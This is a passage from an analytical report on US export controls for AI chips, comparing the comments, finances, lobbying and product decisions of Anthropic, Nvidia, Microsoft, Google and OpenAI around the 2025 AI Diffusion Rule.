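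The statement, as Fortune quoted it, did not address Anthropic's best example. According to the comment, Singaporean prosecutors alleged that local firms had run a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips. That sum would buy at most 16,600 H100s at $23,500 each, and somewhat fewer in practice because servers contain other expensive parts. A smuggler can send servers as ordinary freight with false papers, without hiding anything in a fake baby bump. Anthropic also cited a press report that several smuggling networks regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million. If the Singapore allegations are true, chips were smuggled through a Tier 2 country on a scale that matters for AI.

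### From chips for China to caps for Tier 2

Even if China badly needs American chips, a cap on chip exports to India or Switzerland is justified only if many chips leak to China from Tier 2 countries or the United States would otherwise lose a large part of its AI infrastructure to those countries.

Anthropic did not estimate how many chips were smuggled in total. By its own figures, smuggling appears to have been small compared with legal sales until April 2025. It cited Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, and the Singapore case was worth about 2.4 per cent of that. The gap is narrower in computing power, because the H20 is much less powerful than the H100. Measured by TPP, the orders equalled about 195,000 H100s, nearly 12 times the most that the Singapore scheme could have supplied. Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught, so the real total may have been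 much larger. As Anthropic itself pointed out, smuggling through third countries also mattered more once the government restricted the H20 in April.

The Singapore case also shows that a licence requirement and a cap restrict exports in different ways. The 16,600 H100s would have fitted within a cap of 50,000, but under the worldwide licence requirement the firms would have had to apply to BIS and name the buyer, or spread the order over about ten companies to stay within the small-order exception. A cap would have helped only by limiting how many chips a country could leak if the checks on its buyers failed.

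The evidence on smuggling supports checks on buyers, which Anthropic and Microsoft both wanted in some form. They disagreed about caps, as Microsoft wanted security standards without them. Anthropic's case for caps relied more on its argument about data centres moving abroad than on smuggling, and its evidence for that argument was analogies with other industries and forecasts of demand.

### What Anthropic asked for

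Anthropic's most urgent request was that the rule take effect on 15 May as planned and stay in force while the government worked on any changes. It wrote that Chinese companies would otherwise use the delay to stockpile chips, at a time when powerful AI might be only 18 to 36 months away. BIS had made the same argument about stockpiling in 2023 to defend its practice of adopting chip rules before taking comments.

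Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies were already stockpiling ahead of the deadline, but cited no source. Its sourced examples were the H20 orders and Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, which rose by 46 per cent in 2023 to $27.4 billion. Neither involves H100s bought through Tier 2 countries, but both show buyers hurrying to get ahead of a restriction, and buyers could reasonably be expected to do the same here. The drawback of Anthropic's approach is that exporters and cloud companies would have had to build systems to comply with provisions that the government might then have changed.

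Anthropic softened its request on the tiers between March and April. In March it had asked only for an extra condition, the agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling. In April it kept that condition but also suggested that Tier 2 countries with good data-centre security and strong controls on technology should be able to move up a tier and buy more chips. This brought it somewhat closer to OpenAI, which also wanted countries to be able to earn better treatment. Anthropic did not say how many more chips a country should get. The rule already let a country double its cap by agreement, so the proposal would have changed little unless it allowed a country more than 100,000 H100s.

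The agreements for high-risk countries would also have had to address renting computing power to China over the internet. This addition matters because a Chinese company can use a cluster in Malaysia without anyone smuggling a chip. But Anthropic put the duty on foreign governments and did not ask for a similar limit on American cloud companies, including its investors Amazon and Google.

The public blog post leaves out the condition for high-risk countries and describes the agreements only as a way for Tier 2 countries to get more chips, which makes Anthropic's position seem milder than it was.

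#### The small-order exception

Anthropic again asked for a lower limit on the small-order exception, and again left the number to the government. It explained in the blog post that people could avoid scrutiny by making several purchases just under the limit.

The rule made that harder than Anthropic implied, since the limit covered a buyer's purchases from all sellers. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set a single limit for all subsidiaries of one parent company and required the seller to send BIS a copy of the buyer's certificate within 30 days of the shipment. A buyer who placed several large orders would therefore have had to lie to a supplier in writing or use companies with no visible common owner. Smugglers do both, so the exception was still a weakness, but BIS would have had records to work from.

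Anthropic did not mention a simpler gap. The limit applied to each calendar year, so a buyer could legally have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later in January, for about $80 million in total, without a licence or a false statement.

Halving the limit to 850 chips would have roughly doubled the number of front companies a smuggler needed to collect 50,000 chips, from about 30 to about 59. A lower limit would also have required more universities and ordinary businesses to apply to BIS for a licence.

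#### More money for a shrinking budget

Anthropic asked for more enforcement money for BIS at a time when the government was cutting the agency's budget. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported in April that the administration had decided on a 10.5 per cent cut for the year. The rule Anthropic wanted to keep would have required licences worldwide, so BIS would have had many more applications to process with less money. Anthropic named no sum, but asked for an assessment of what BIS could already do.

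Anthropic also repeated its March request for export restrictions on certain model weights. Those restrictions could cover models that Anthropic trains, so this request, at least, could limit the company's own business.

### The chip industry's comment

The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comment on 15 April, a month early, to give the new administration time to act before companies had to comply. It called the rule "flawed" and asked for a "significant rethink". The comment closely matches Nvidia's January attack on the rule but is much more specific.

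The association wanted BIS to replace the three tiers with the country groups already in its regulations, which exporters know. It complained that BIS had put "more than twenty NATO allies" in Tier 2. The correct number is 19, since 12 of America's 31 NATO allies were in Tier 1, but the complaint is still fair because BIS had excluded most of them from the top tier.

It also objected to the caps for reasons other than lost sales. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so India could license no more chips than Luxembourg. The caps would have given companies a reason to apply early and request more chips than they needed, to secure their share and block competitors. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. Chips imported to replace broken ones might also count toward the cap, though they would add no computing power.

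The association also described a technical fault that BIS could have fixed without removing the caps. A chip often crosses several borders during manufacture, first as a wafer, then as a cut piece of silicon, then as a finished part. The association believed that BIS's rules would count the chip's total processing performance (TPP) again in each country. In its example, chips with a combined TPP of 0.9 million would be counted as 2.7 million by the end of production. Countries with many chip factories could therefore have reached their caps without operating any AI data centres.

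The association wanted the opposite of what Anthropic wanted on the small-order exception. Some of its members had nearly quadrupled their products' TPP in two years, and they expected it to double or triple from there. For a chip four times as powerful as the H100, the limit would fall from 1,700 chips to 425. The buyer would still get the same total computing power, but frontier models would need more over time, so a fixed limit would be increasingly far below the level that had worried BIS. This is a good argument if the danger is a Tier 2 buyer training a frontier model, but it doesn't address Anthropic's concern that smugglers could combine many small orders.

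The association also asked BIS to allow small orders through distributors when the manufacturer knows the final customer. It argued that suppliers of data-centre equipment already have to know their customers' plans. But BIS had excluded distributors to keep the final buyer identifiable, and a dishonest distributor could lie to the manufacturer about who that buyer is.

Parts of the comment suit Nvidia much better than Microsoft or Google. The association wrote that the universal authorisation seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, which would have included Microsoft and Google. Nvidia sells to them, but also to their smaller competitors and to foreign governments, and it would rather have many customers than a few powerful ones. The association ended by reminding BIS that companies can use AI computing power without ever holding a chip, and that chip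 companies cannot control this. It had not addressed cloud access in its comment on the October 2023 controls.

Like Anthropic, the association offered little evidence for its central claim. It predicted that the caps would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers, and cited two newspaper reports about Chinese cloud companies expanding abroad. One, about a Huawei data centre in Egypt, dates from May 2024, eight months before the rule. The reports show that Chinese competitors existed, but not that the caps would send customers to them.

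### No known filings from the other four

In March, Google had told the White House that it planned to submit a more detailed analysis of the rule by 15 May. No comment from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Nvidia is known, though any of them may be among the unnamed senders of the 67 comments. A company could not have kept a comment entirely secret, because the Bureau of Industry and Security required a public version of any filing that contained confidential business information.

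The rescission probably came before some companies had filed their comments. BIS announced its decision on 13 May, two days before the deadline, and the press had reported it even earlier. A company that planned to comment in the last week no longer had its main reason to do so. The lack of a comment from Google leaves a gap in the record, because its March submission did not name the provisions it objected to.

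Others commented even after the announcement. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, dated its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) the next day, 14 May, and wrote that its points applied to export controls in general. Google or Microsoft could have commented too, since the government had promised a replacement for the rule, but they may have preferred to talk to officials directly.

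### Arguments the companies left out

In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports strong controls, described a leak that Anthropic did not mention. It cited reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made enough silicon for Huawei to build a million Ascend 910C chips despite American sanctions. At 79 per cent of an H100's speed, a million of these chips would match about 790,000 H100s, or the combined caps of nearly 16 countries. Taiwan was in Tier 1, so limits on chip imports in Tier 2 would not have prevented this. BIS had separately tightened its rules for chip factories in January, but the Semiconductor Industry Association discussed those rules only as a source of uncertainty and double counting.

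IAPS concluded that allies, too, should uphold American controls or face strict import limits. It also recommended technology that verifies a chip's location, which could reveal diversion after a sale. OpenAI had suggested safeguards of this general kind in March. Anthropic did not discuss them in its comment, although they would have addressed its concern about front companies more directly than a lower limit on orders, because it is harder for a buyer to fake a chip's location than to lie on a form.

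MIRI departed furthest from the companies' positions by connecting export controls with a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. Anthropic warned that its own models were getting better at advising on steps towards biological weapons, but it gave this as a reason to keep the technology from those who might misuse it, and asked for nothing that would slow development in the United States.

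## What company accounts and lobbying records show

In their comments and submissions, the companies predicted lost sales or a lost American lead, but gave few figures about their own business. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, must report their finances to shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period. Anthropic's accounts became public only in October 2026, in the registration statement for its share offering. By then it was far larger than when it commented on the AI Diffusion Rule in April 2025.

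### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 (ended 26 January 2025) was its first full year under the October 2023 controls. The amounts below come from the *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China, including Hong Kong | China's share | Everywhere except the US, Taiwan and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
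| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $2.1 billion (3.5%) |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $4.4 billion (3.3%) |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $4.3 billion (2.0%) |

Nvidia's sales in China doubled in the year after the October 2023 controls, but China's share of revenue hardly changed because the rest of the business grew about as fast. Nvidia had correctly told investors to expect no meaningful near-term effect. The accounts cannot show how much more it would have sold if Chinese customers had been allowed to buy the H100.

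Nvidia sorts these sales by where the customer is headquartered. A Chinese company's purchase for a data centre in Malaysia counts as Chinese revenue, but a purchase by a smuggler's front company in Singapore does not. The figures are therefore a fair guide to Nvidia's open business with Chinese companies, but they do not measure diversion.

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, its *Form 10-K*, also explains why the H20 was so valuable. Nvidia wrote that it had received no licences to ship its restricted products to China. The notification procedure was formally much milder than a presumption of denial, but it had not led to any approvals for Chinese customers either. In practice, Nvidia could sell a data-centre chip in China only if it stayed below all four thresholds set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the H20 narrowly did.

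### The cost of the H20 restriction

On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported total revenue of $44.1 billion for the quarter to 27 April. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in that quarter, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter.

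| Item | Amount | As a share of that quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| H20 sales in the quarter | $4.6 billion | 10% |
| H20 sales blocked in the quarter | $2.5 billion | 6% |
| H20 sales expected to be lost in the next quarter | $8 billion | 18% |

The charge is the most certain of the losses, because Nvidia had already made the chips or committed to paying for them, though the company revised it from an initial estimate of $5.5 billion. The figure for lost sales is Nvidia's own estimate of what customers would have bought. Nvidia had good reason to be careful with that figure because investors were relying on it, but it also had some reason to make the damage look large to Washington.

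The $10.5 billion of sales Nvidia lost in six months equalled only 5 per cent of its revenue for the year. A year later, it reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, up 85 per cent from the same quarter the year before, and forecast $91 billion for the next quarter without assuming any Chinese sales of data-centre computing chips. Nvidia did not need China to grow, but it still had a strong financial reason to want the market back, because Chinese sales would have added to that growth.

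The H20 controls probably cost Nvidia's executives little in performance pay. The Energy Mag reported that the executives' highest revenue goal for fiscal 2026 automatically fell from $190 billion to $160 billion after the controls. Nvidia's actual revenue exceeded both figures.

### Nvidia and the AI Diffusion Rule

Customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, and some of those were in Tier 1 countries such as Japan and Germany. That share at first seems too small to explain why Nvidia attacked the rule so fiercely in January 2025.

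The 3.3 per cent figure leaves out many of the chips that ended up in Tier 2. If Microsoft buys chips for a data centre in Poland, Nvidia records the revenue as American. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers and distributors that sell on to others. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24 per cent could have been worth up to $10 billion, and it is not clear how much of that went to Tier 2. Nvidia's exposure to the country caps was therefore larger than 3.3 per cent, but its accounts do not show how much larger.

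In its annual report, Nvidia warned investors that the rule would shrink the market for American chips, encourage customers to invest in foreign alternatives and invite retaliation. It also objected to the universal authorisation, which would have let a few large cloud companies build in most countries with a single approval. Nvidia feared that these companies might then install chips of their own design. Google was the obvious example among the five companies. Three direct customers already accounted for 34 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so it had little to gain from a rule that would concentrate buying further.

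Companies tend to list many risks in annual reports because investors can sue over a risk the company left out. The passage is good evidence of what worried Nvidia, but it contains no estimate of the sales at stake.

The same report gives little support to one of Nvidia's public claims. In January, Nvidia said publicly that the rule would control technology found in mainstream gaming PCs. Six weeks later, it gave investors a list of products that would need a licence worldwide unless an exception applied. The list included chips for data centres and professional workstations, but no gaming card. Nvidia's list for the October 2023 controls had included one, the RTX 4090. Neither list was exhaustive, but Nvidia evidently did not regard gaming cards as a main part of the rule's cost.

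### Microsoft and Google

There is no public total for Microsoft's or Google's investment in Tier 2 countries. The most useful figures come from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in February 2025. They put the company's new investment in Poland at just under 1 per cent of its spending on AI infrastructure for the year. Google gave no comparable figure in its submission to the White House.

Whether Microsoft and Google stood to gain or lose from the rule is less obvious than it is for Nvidia. The rule's percentage limits would have slowed both companies' growth abroad, but its country caps would have held back their local competitors. Microsoft and Google might reasonably have disliked the limits and quietly welcomed the caps. Which mattered more depends on how fast they planned to grow in the capped countries, and neither company has published those plans in enough detail to tell.

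BIS controls powerful tensor processing units, Google's own chips, just as it controls Nvidia's, so under the rule Google would have needed permission to send them to a data centre in India. Having its own chips did make Google less dependent on Nvidia's deliveries. If foreign buyers had dropped out of the queue for H100s, Google would have gained less than a company that used only Nvidia's chips.

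Google also uses its chips to win cloud customers, and Anthropic is one of the largest. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a deal reported to cover up to a million Google chips. A limit on where Google may build data centres therefore also restricts the market for its chips, and in this respect Google's position resembles Nvidia's.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic needed

Computing power limits how much an AI developer can sell, as well as how good its models are. An analyst said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that without enough computing capacity, "Anthropic cannot sell the intelligence".

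Hoffman, Gold and Goswami reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), presumably because he also counted contracts that are not leases. A 1 per cent difference in price on $800 billion of commitments is worth about $8 billion. Anthropic's bills were much smaller in early 2025, but it was already telling BIS that short supply was holding American developers back.

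OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that the company was short of GPUs, and its $500 billion Stargate project is a sign that it expected to need far more. Both companies also stood to gain if Chinese developers had fewer chips. DeepSeek gave away models that competed with theirs, although neither company has said how much revenue it lost as a result.

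#### The investors behind Anthropic

Anthropic's main backers are also its suppliers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company before April 2026, when it committed up to $25 billion more and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. Google reportedly owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic (The State of AI). Documents filed with Anthropic's share offering show that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

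These investors have little formal power over what Anthropic says to the government. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners hold most of the non-voting shares, and the founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. But a company that relies on an investor for both money and chips may still avoid offending it.

Nvidia has since invested in Anthropic too, despite their dispute over export controls. Fortune (2026) listed Nvidia and Microsoft among Anthropic's backers in June 2026, about a year after Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Game Industry Library (2026) puts Nvidia's investments in private companies and infrastructure funds at $17.5 billion for fiscal 2026, most of it in AI developers and startups.

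### Whether export limits free chips for American buyers

In April 2025, Anthropic argued that chips were so scarce that each one sent abroad left one fewer for American data centres. The reasoning is sound, within limits, because TSMC and the makers of memory chips can only expand slowly, so the world's supply of leading AI chips is more or less fixed for a year or two. If the government blocks the sale of 20,000 H100s to a buyer in one country, Nvidia can sell them to the next customer in the queue. American buyers then wait less, or pay less if Nvidia has to lower its price to find a customer.

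This works only if American buyers want the chip and cannot already get enough of it. They did not want the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. When the government restricted it, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, which it would hardly have done if American companies had been eager to buy the chips. The restriction may still have helped those companies later by freeing factory capacity for better chips.

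Nvidia's accounts put a rough limit on that later effect. Its revenue from American customers rose by $72.1 billion in fiscal 2026, while its Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion:

5.4 ÷ 72.1 ≈ 7 per cent

Even if American buyers had taken over all the capacity behind the fall in Chinese sales, this would account for only a small part of the increase in American sales. The fall may understate the effect, because Chinese sales would probably have grown without the restriction. The $30 billion cut in the executives' revenue goal gives a much larger estimate, equal to 42 per cent of the increase. On either measure, most of the growth in American sales had other sources, such as higher production.

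The AI Diffusion Rule would have been a better test, because buyers in Tier 2 countries wanted the same chips as buyers in the United States. The government dropped the rule before anyone had to comply, so there is no direct evidence that export limits gave American companies more chips. Anthropic's argument remains a plausible prediction.

Congress considered a more direct way of putting American buyers first, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Its supporters must have believed that exports could leave American buyers short. In December 2025, lawmakers kept the Act out of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a major victory for Nvidia.

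### Lobbying

American law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobbied on. They do not have to say which side they took or how they divided the money between subjects. Microsoft and Google also lobby on taxes, privacy, competition law and other subjects, so only part of their spending concerned chips, and the reports don't show how much.

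The half-year figures below come from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, and those for 2024 were calculated from the percentage increases it reports. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, gives the 2025 totals for Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Quartz (2026) gives Anthropic's.

| Company | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
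| Alphabet (Google) | about $7.3 million | $7.8 million | $13.1 million |
| Microsoft | about $5.1 million | $5.2 million | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia | about $0.3 million | $1.6 million | $4.9 million |
| OpenAI | about $0.8 million | $1.2 million | no figure found |
| Anthropic | no figure found | no figure found | $3.1 million |

The only lobbying figures found for 2023 are Anthropic's, and they conflict. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000 for that year, the company's first as a lobbying client. Longterm Wiki, summarising a news report, gives $280,000 for 2023 and $720,000 for 2024. On either 2023 figure, Anthropic's spending grew more than tenfold in two years.

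Nvidia's lobbying total for 2025 was $4.9 million, seven times its total for 2024. The increase fits the impression its January statement gave, that Nvidia had long left politics to others but had now decided to fight for itself. The expense was still trivial for a company that took in as much every 12 minutes of fiscal 2026. Lobbying costs so little compared with the sales at stake that spending is a poor measure of how much a company cares.

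#### The export issues in the filings

Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, while the AI Diffusion Rule was awaiting its start date. Quiver Quantitative's copy of the filing lists export controls and BIS's interim final rule "00636", the last part of the AI Diffusion Rule's document number in the Federal Register. The filing is the only formal record that Nvidia lobbied on the rule in its own name. Nvidia is not known to have submitted a comment on the rule to BIS.

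Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked in the third quarter, at $1.9 million. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, connects the rise with bills to tighten chip controls on China. Nvidia's fourth-quarter filing, available from Quiver Quantitative, named the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported chips to report their location. Nvidia had told investors in February that the government might demand tracking or remote disabling of its chips. Nvidia did not state in the filing that it opposed the bill, but its annual report leaves little doubt that it saw such requirements as a threat.

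Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying filing listed BIS's export controls and the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Legis1 found that the filing also named the AI Diffusion Rule, months after the government had said it would not enforce the rule. Anthropic may have been trying to influence the replacement that the government had promised.

The evidence on Google, Microsoft and OpenAI is thinner. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* lists export controls as a lobbying subject shared by Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies, but for the second quarter of 2026. No known OpenAI filing from 2023 to 2025 mentions chip exports.

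### Predicted and actual positions

The middle column below contains the position that each company's finances alone would lead one to expect.

| Company | Expected from its finances | Position taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Oppose limits everywhere, above all in China | Rejected the AI Diffusion Rule entirely; warned against wider controls on China |
| Microsoft | Remove limits on its own growth; perhaps keep those on local rivals | Asked to abolish the caps and keep the security standards |
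| Google | The same, with more concern for where it can install its own chips | Criticised burdens on US cloud companies, without details |
| OpenAI | Strict controls on China; few limits where it wants to build | Asked for both |
| Anthropic | Strict controls on China; limits elsewhere if they ease the chip shortage; no new duties for itself or its backers | Asked for strict limits on both; also for controls on some model weights |

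Nvidia's and OpenAI's requests closely fit their commercial interests. It is a little surprising, though, that Nvidia's strongest formal statement was about a rule that mainly changed sales to countries other than China, which provided 19 per cent of its revenue. Sales to Poland are easier to defend to an American audience than sales to China, and that may have influenced what Nvidia said in public. When the H20 restriction came, Jensen Huang criticised it but said he trusted President Trump.

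Microsoft's position makes sense only if it cared more about growth than about protection from local rivals. Smith asked the government to abolish the caps, which meant offering to give up an advantage over cloud companies in countries like India. He argued that customers' confidence mattered more, and there is no reason in the accounts to doubt that Microsoft believed this.

#### OpenAI's two requests

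OpenAI asked for open markets in most of the world and strict controls on China, possibly including new ones. Both requests suited its business plans. OpenAI had excluded China from its definition of its potential market, so the controls lost it no customers there and weakened its Chinese rivals. Foreign data centres that run OpenAI's models bring in customers elsewhere.

The two requests conflict on chip supply. If OpenAI had wanted only cheaper chips for itself, it would have asked to keep the caps on Tier 2 countries, as Anthropic did. Its request to remove them suggests it expected to gain more from new foreign markets than it would lose from competition for chips.

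#### Anthropic against its own investor

Anthropic supported a rule that Google criticised, and the condition Anthropic proposed for data centres in high-risk countries would, if read literally, have restricted Google's own sites. Google's stake of about 14 per cent in Anthropic could not have made up for this, because Anthropic would have to gain about seven dollars in value to offset each dollar of cloud business Google lost.

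The disagreement is decent evidence that Google did not dictate Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may still have been acting in its own interest, because a developer that rents computing power can benefit from rules that inconvenience the owner. Anthropic did take a risk by annoying companies it depended on for chips and money. Its later deals with Google and Nvidia's investment in it suggest that the risk was not very large, though Anthropic could not have been sure of that at the time.

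#### Why a match does not prove a motive

When a company asks for what suits it, people often conclude that it asked because it suited it. The request alone can't support that. Suppose that a company interested only in profit would back chip controls on China 90 times in 100, and that one sincerely worried about Chinese AI would do so 95 times in 100. Someone who thought both explanations equally likely at first should then put the chance of sincerity at:

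0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent

The request is almost no evidence of whether the company is sincere. A costly request would be stronger evidence. A company interested only in profit would make one perhaps 10 times in 100 and a sincere company 60 times, so the same calculation would give an 86 per cent chance that the company is sincere.

Few of the requests would have been costly to the company making them. Anthropic's support for export restrictions on certain model weights comes closest, but the company already did not publish its weights, so the cost would probably have been modest. Microsoft wanted to keep security standards that would have cost it money but burdened smaller competitors more. OpenAI suggested safeguards inside chips, which Nvidia would have had to build.

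Nvidia is not known to have asked for any limit on its own sales. But almost every chip control would have cost it revenue, so it would have opposed them whether it thought them harmful or only wanted the money. The same problem applies to Anthropic on China, where its financial incentive was to support controls. Motives can also be mixed in ways that company accounts cannot separate, since people who fear powerful AI are more likely to found a company like Anthropic, and people who believe in selling chips to everyone are more likely to rise at Nvidia.

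## What the companies did: products, deals and customers

Asking the government for a rule costs a company almost nothing, while redesigning a chip or turning customers away costs money, so a company's conduct is usually a better guide to its priorities than its policy requests are. Conduct is a poor guide to what the company thinks of the rules, however. Nvidia had a commercial reason to sell China whatever the law allowed, whether or not it thought the limits were sensible. Microsoft could not ship an H100 to the United Arab Emirates without a licence, whatever it thought of licensing. The most informative decisions are those the law left to the company.

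### Nvidia's chips for China

The A100, the H100's predecessor, reached both October 2022 thresholds, one for computing power and one for connection speed. Nvidia replaced it in China with the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to a Chinese distributor's specification that eeNews Europe reported.

Nvidia could produce the A800 quickly because it did not need a new design. Large chips often leave the factory with small defects, so Nvidia builds in spare circuits and a way to switch parts off afterwards. CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s, which slowed their connections but left their processing power unchanged. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of its financial year, which ended about three weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule. A blown fuse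 is permanent, which fits a spokesperson's assurance in Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

The H800 followed in March 2023. A Chinese industry source told Reuters that the chip transferred data at about half the H100's rate (*Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*). Nvidia would not describe the differences. According to Tom's Hardware, the H800 also lacked the H100's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters far more for scientific simulation than for AI. Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the chip, according to Data Center Dynamics.

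A slower connection between chips lengthens training, but not necessarily by much. If a training run on H100s spends a fifth of its time waiting for data from other chips, halving the connection speed doubles that wait and makes the run 20 per cent longer. Engineers can recover some of that time by having the chips calculate while data is on its way, and a company with enough money can buy more chips.

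In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from its test and added the density limit to "preempt future workarounds" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*). The A800 and H800 now needed licences that Nvidia had little hope of getting, and the company might have to cancel over $5 billion of Chinese orders (Lim, 2023, *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*).

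Nvidia designed three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2. It cut the H20's arithmetic power, which BIS now measured, to 15 per cent of the H100's. It no longer had any legal reason to slow the connections between chips. Jensen Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia had reconfigured its products so that they were "not software hackable in any way", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

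| Chip | Reached China | What Nvidia reduced | When the government restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | Connection speed, by a third | October 2023 |
| H800 | March 2023 | Connection speed, by about half | October 2023 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Arithmetic power, by about 85 per cent compared with the H100 | April 2025 |

The change of product hurt Nvidia for a while. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, once as much as 25%, had dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage, and that the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected a similar share in the following quarter.

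#### Obeying the limit and defeating its purpose

Nvidia's defence is that it obeyed a published limit. When US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo criticised chipmakers for designing around the rules, a spokesperson replied that Nvidia was following "the government's clear guidelines", according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* (2023). BIS could have barred all AI chips from China but chose a threshold instead, so it meant to leave some of them legal.

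The government also knew what Nvidia was selling. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood internally by December 2022 that such sales would undo the policy's intended effect. Nvidia released the H800 in March 2023, and BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. BIS could have acted sooner by telling Nvidia that a particular chip needed a licence, as the government did with the H20 in 2025.

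Critics answer that Nvidia knew BIS wanted to stop China from training advanced models, yet slowed the connections while keeping all the arithmetic power that training requires. IFP, which favours strict controls, points out that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s. Nvidia confirmed the use of H800s when it responded to a claim that DeepSeek had obtained H100s through shell companies, saying that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products". By Nvidia's own account, then, a chip it made to fit the 2022 rule helped to train the models that alarmed Washington.

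Both sides are right about the A800 and H800, since Nvidia complied with the rule and the rule largely failed. The criticism is weaker for the H20, because Nvidia gave up most of the capability that BIS had decided to control. The chip remained useful because of its fast memory, which BIS had not limited.

In a December 2023 speech, Raimondo promised that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Nvidia had already designed the H20 by then, but the government did not restrict it for another 16 months. Officials may have judged the H20 weak enough to tolerate, or they may have been slow to act. Raimondo complained in the same speech that BIS had a budget of only $200 million.

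None of this conflicts with what Nvidia asked for. It opposed wider limits in public and sold up to the existing ones.

### Google's chips and the difference between renting and selling

Google can earn money abroad from its tensor processing units without exporting them, by renting out time on them in its own data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat such rentals as exports. In its October 2023 rule, it expressed concern about Chinese customers renting chips this way but did not prohibit it. The rule does not establish that Google rented its own chips to Chinese customers.

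Google's best-known outside customer for its AI chips is Anthropic, an American company. Their deal reportedly covers up to a million chips and needs no export licence if the chips stay in the United States. Having a large customer at home makes Google somewhat less dependent on foreign demand, but a company in that position might support export controls, oppose them or be indifferent.

Selling chips for a customer's own data centre abroad would put Google in Nvidia's position, with licences and country caps directly limiting its sales.

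### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which it describes as the "sovereign AI company" of the United Arab Emirates. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a contract with each other, called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards on physical and computer security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Microsoft says it also consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the text in response.

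Microsoft also needed export licences, because the October 2023 controls covered the Emirates. In November 2025 it said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under the Biden administration, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, in Nvidia's much newer GB300s.

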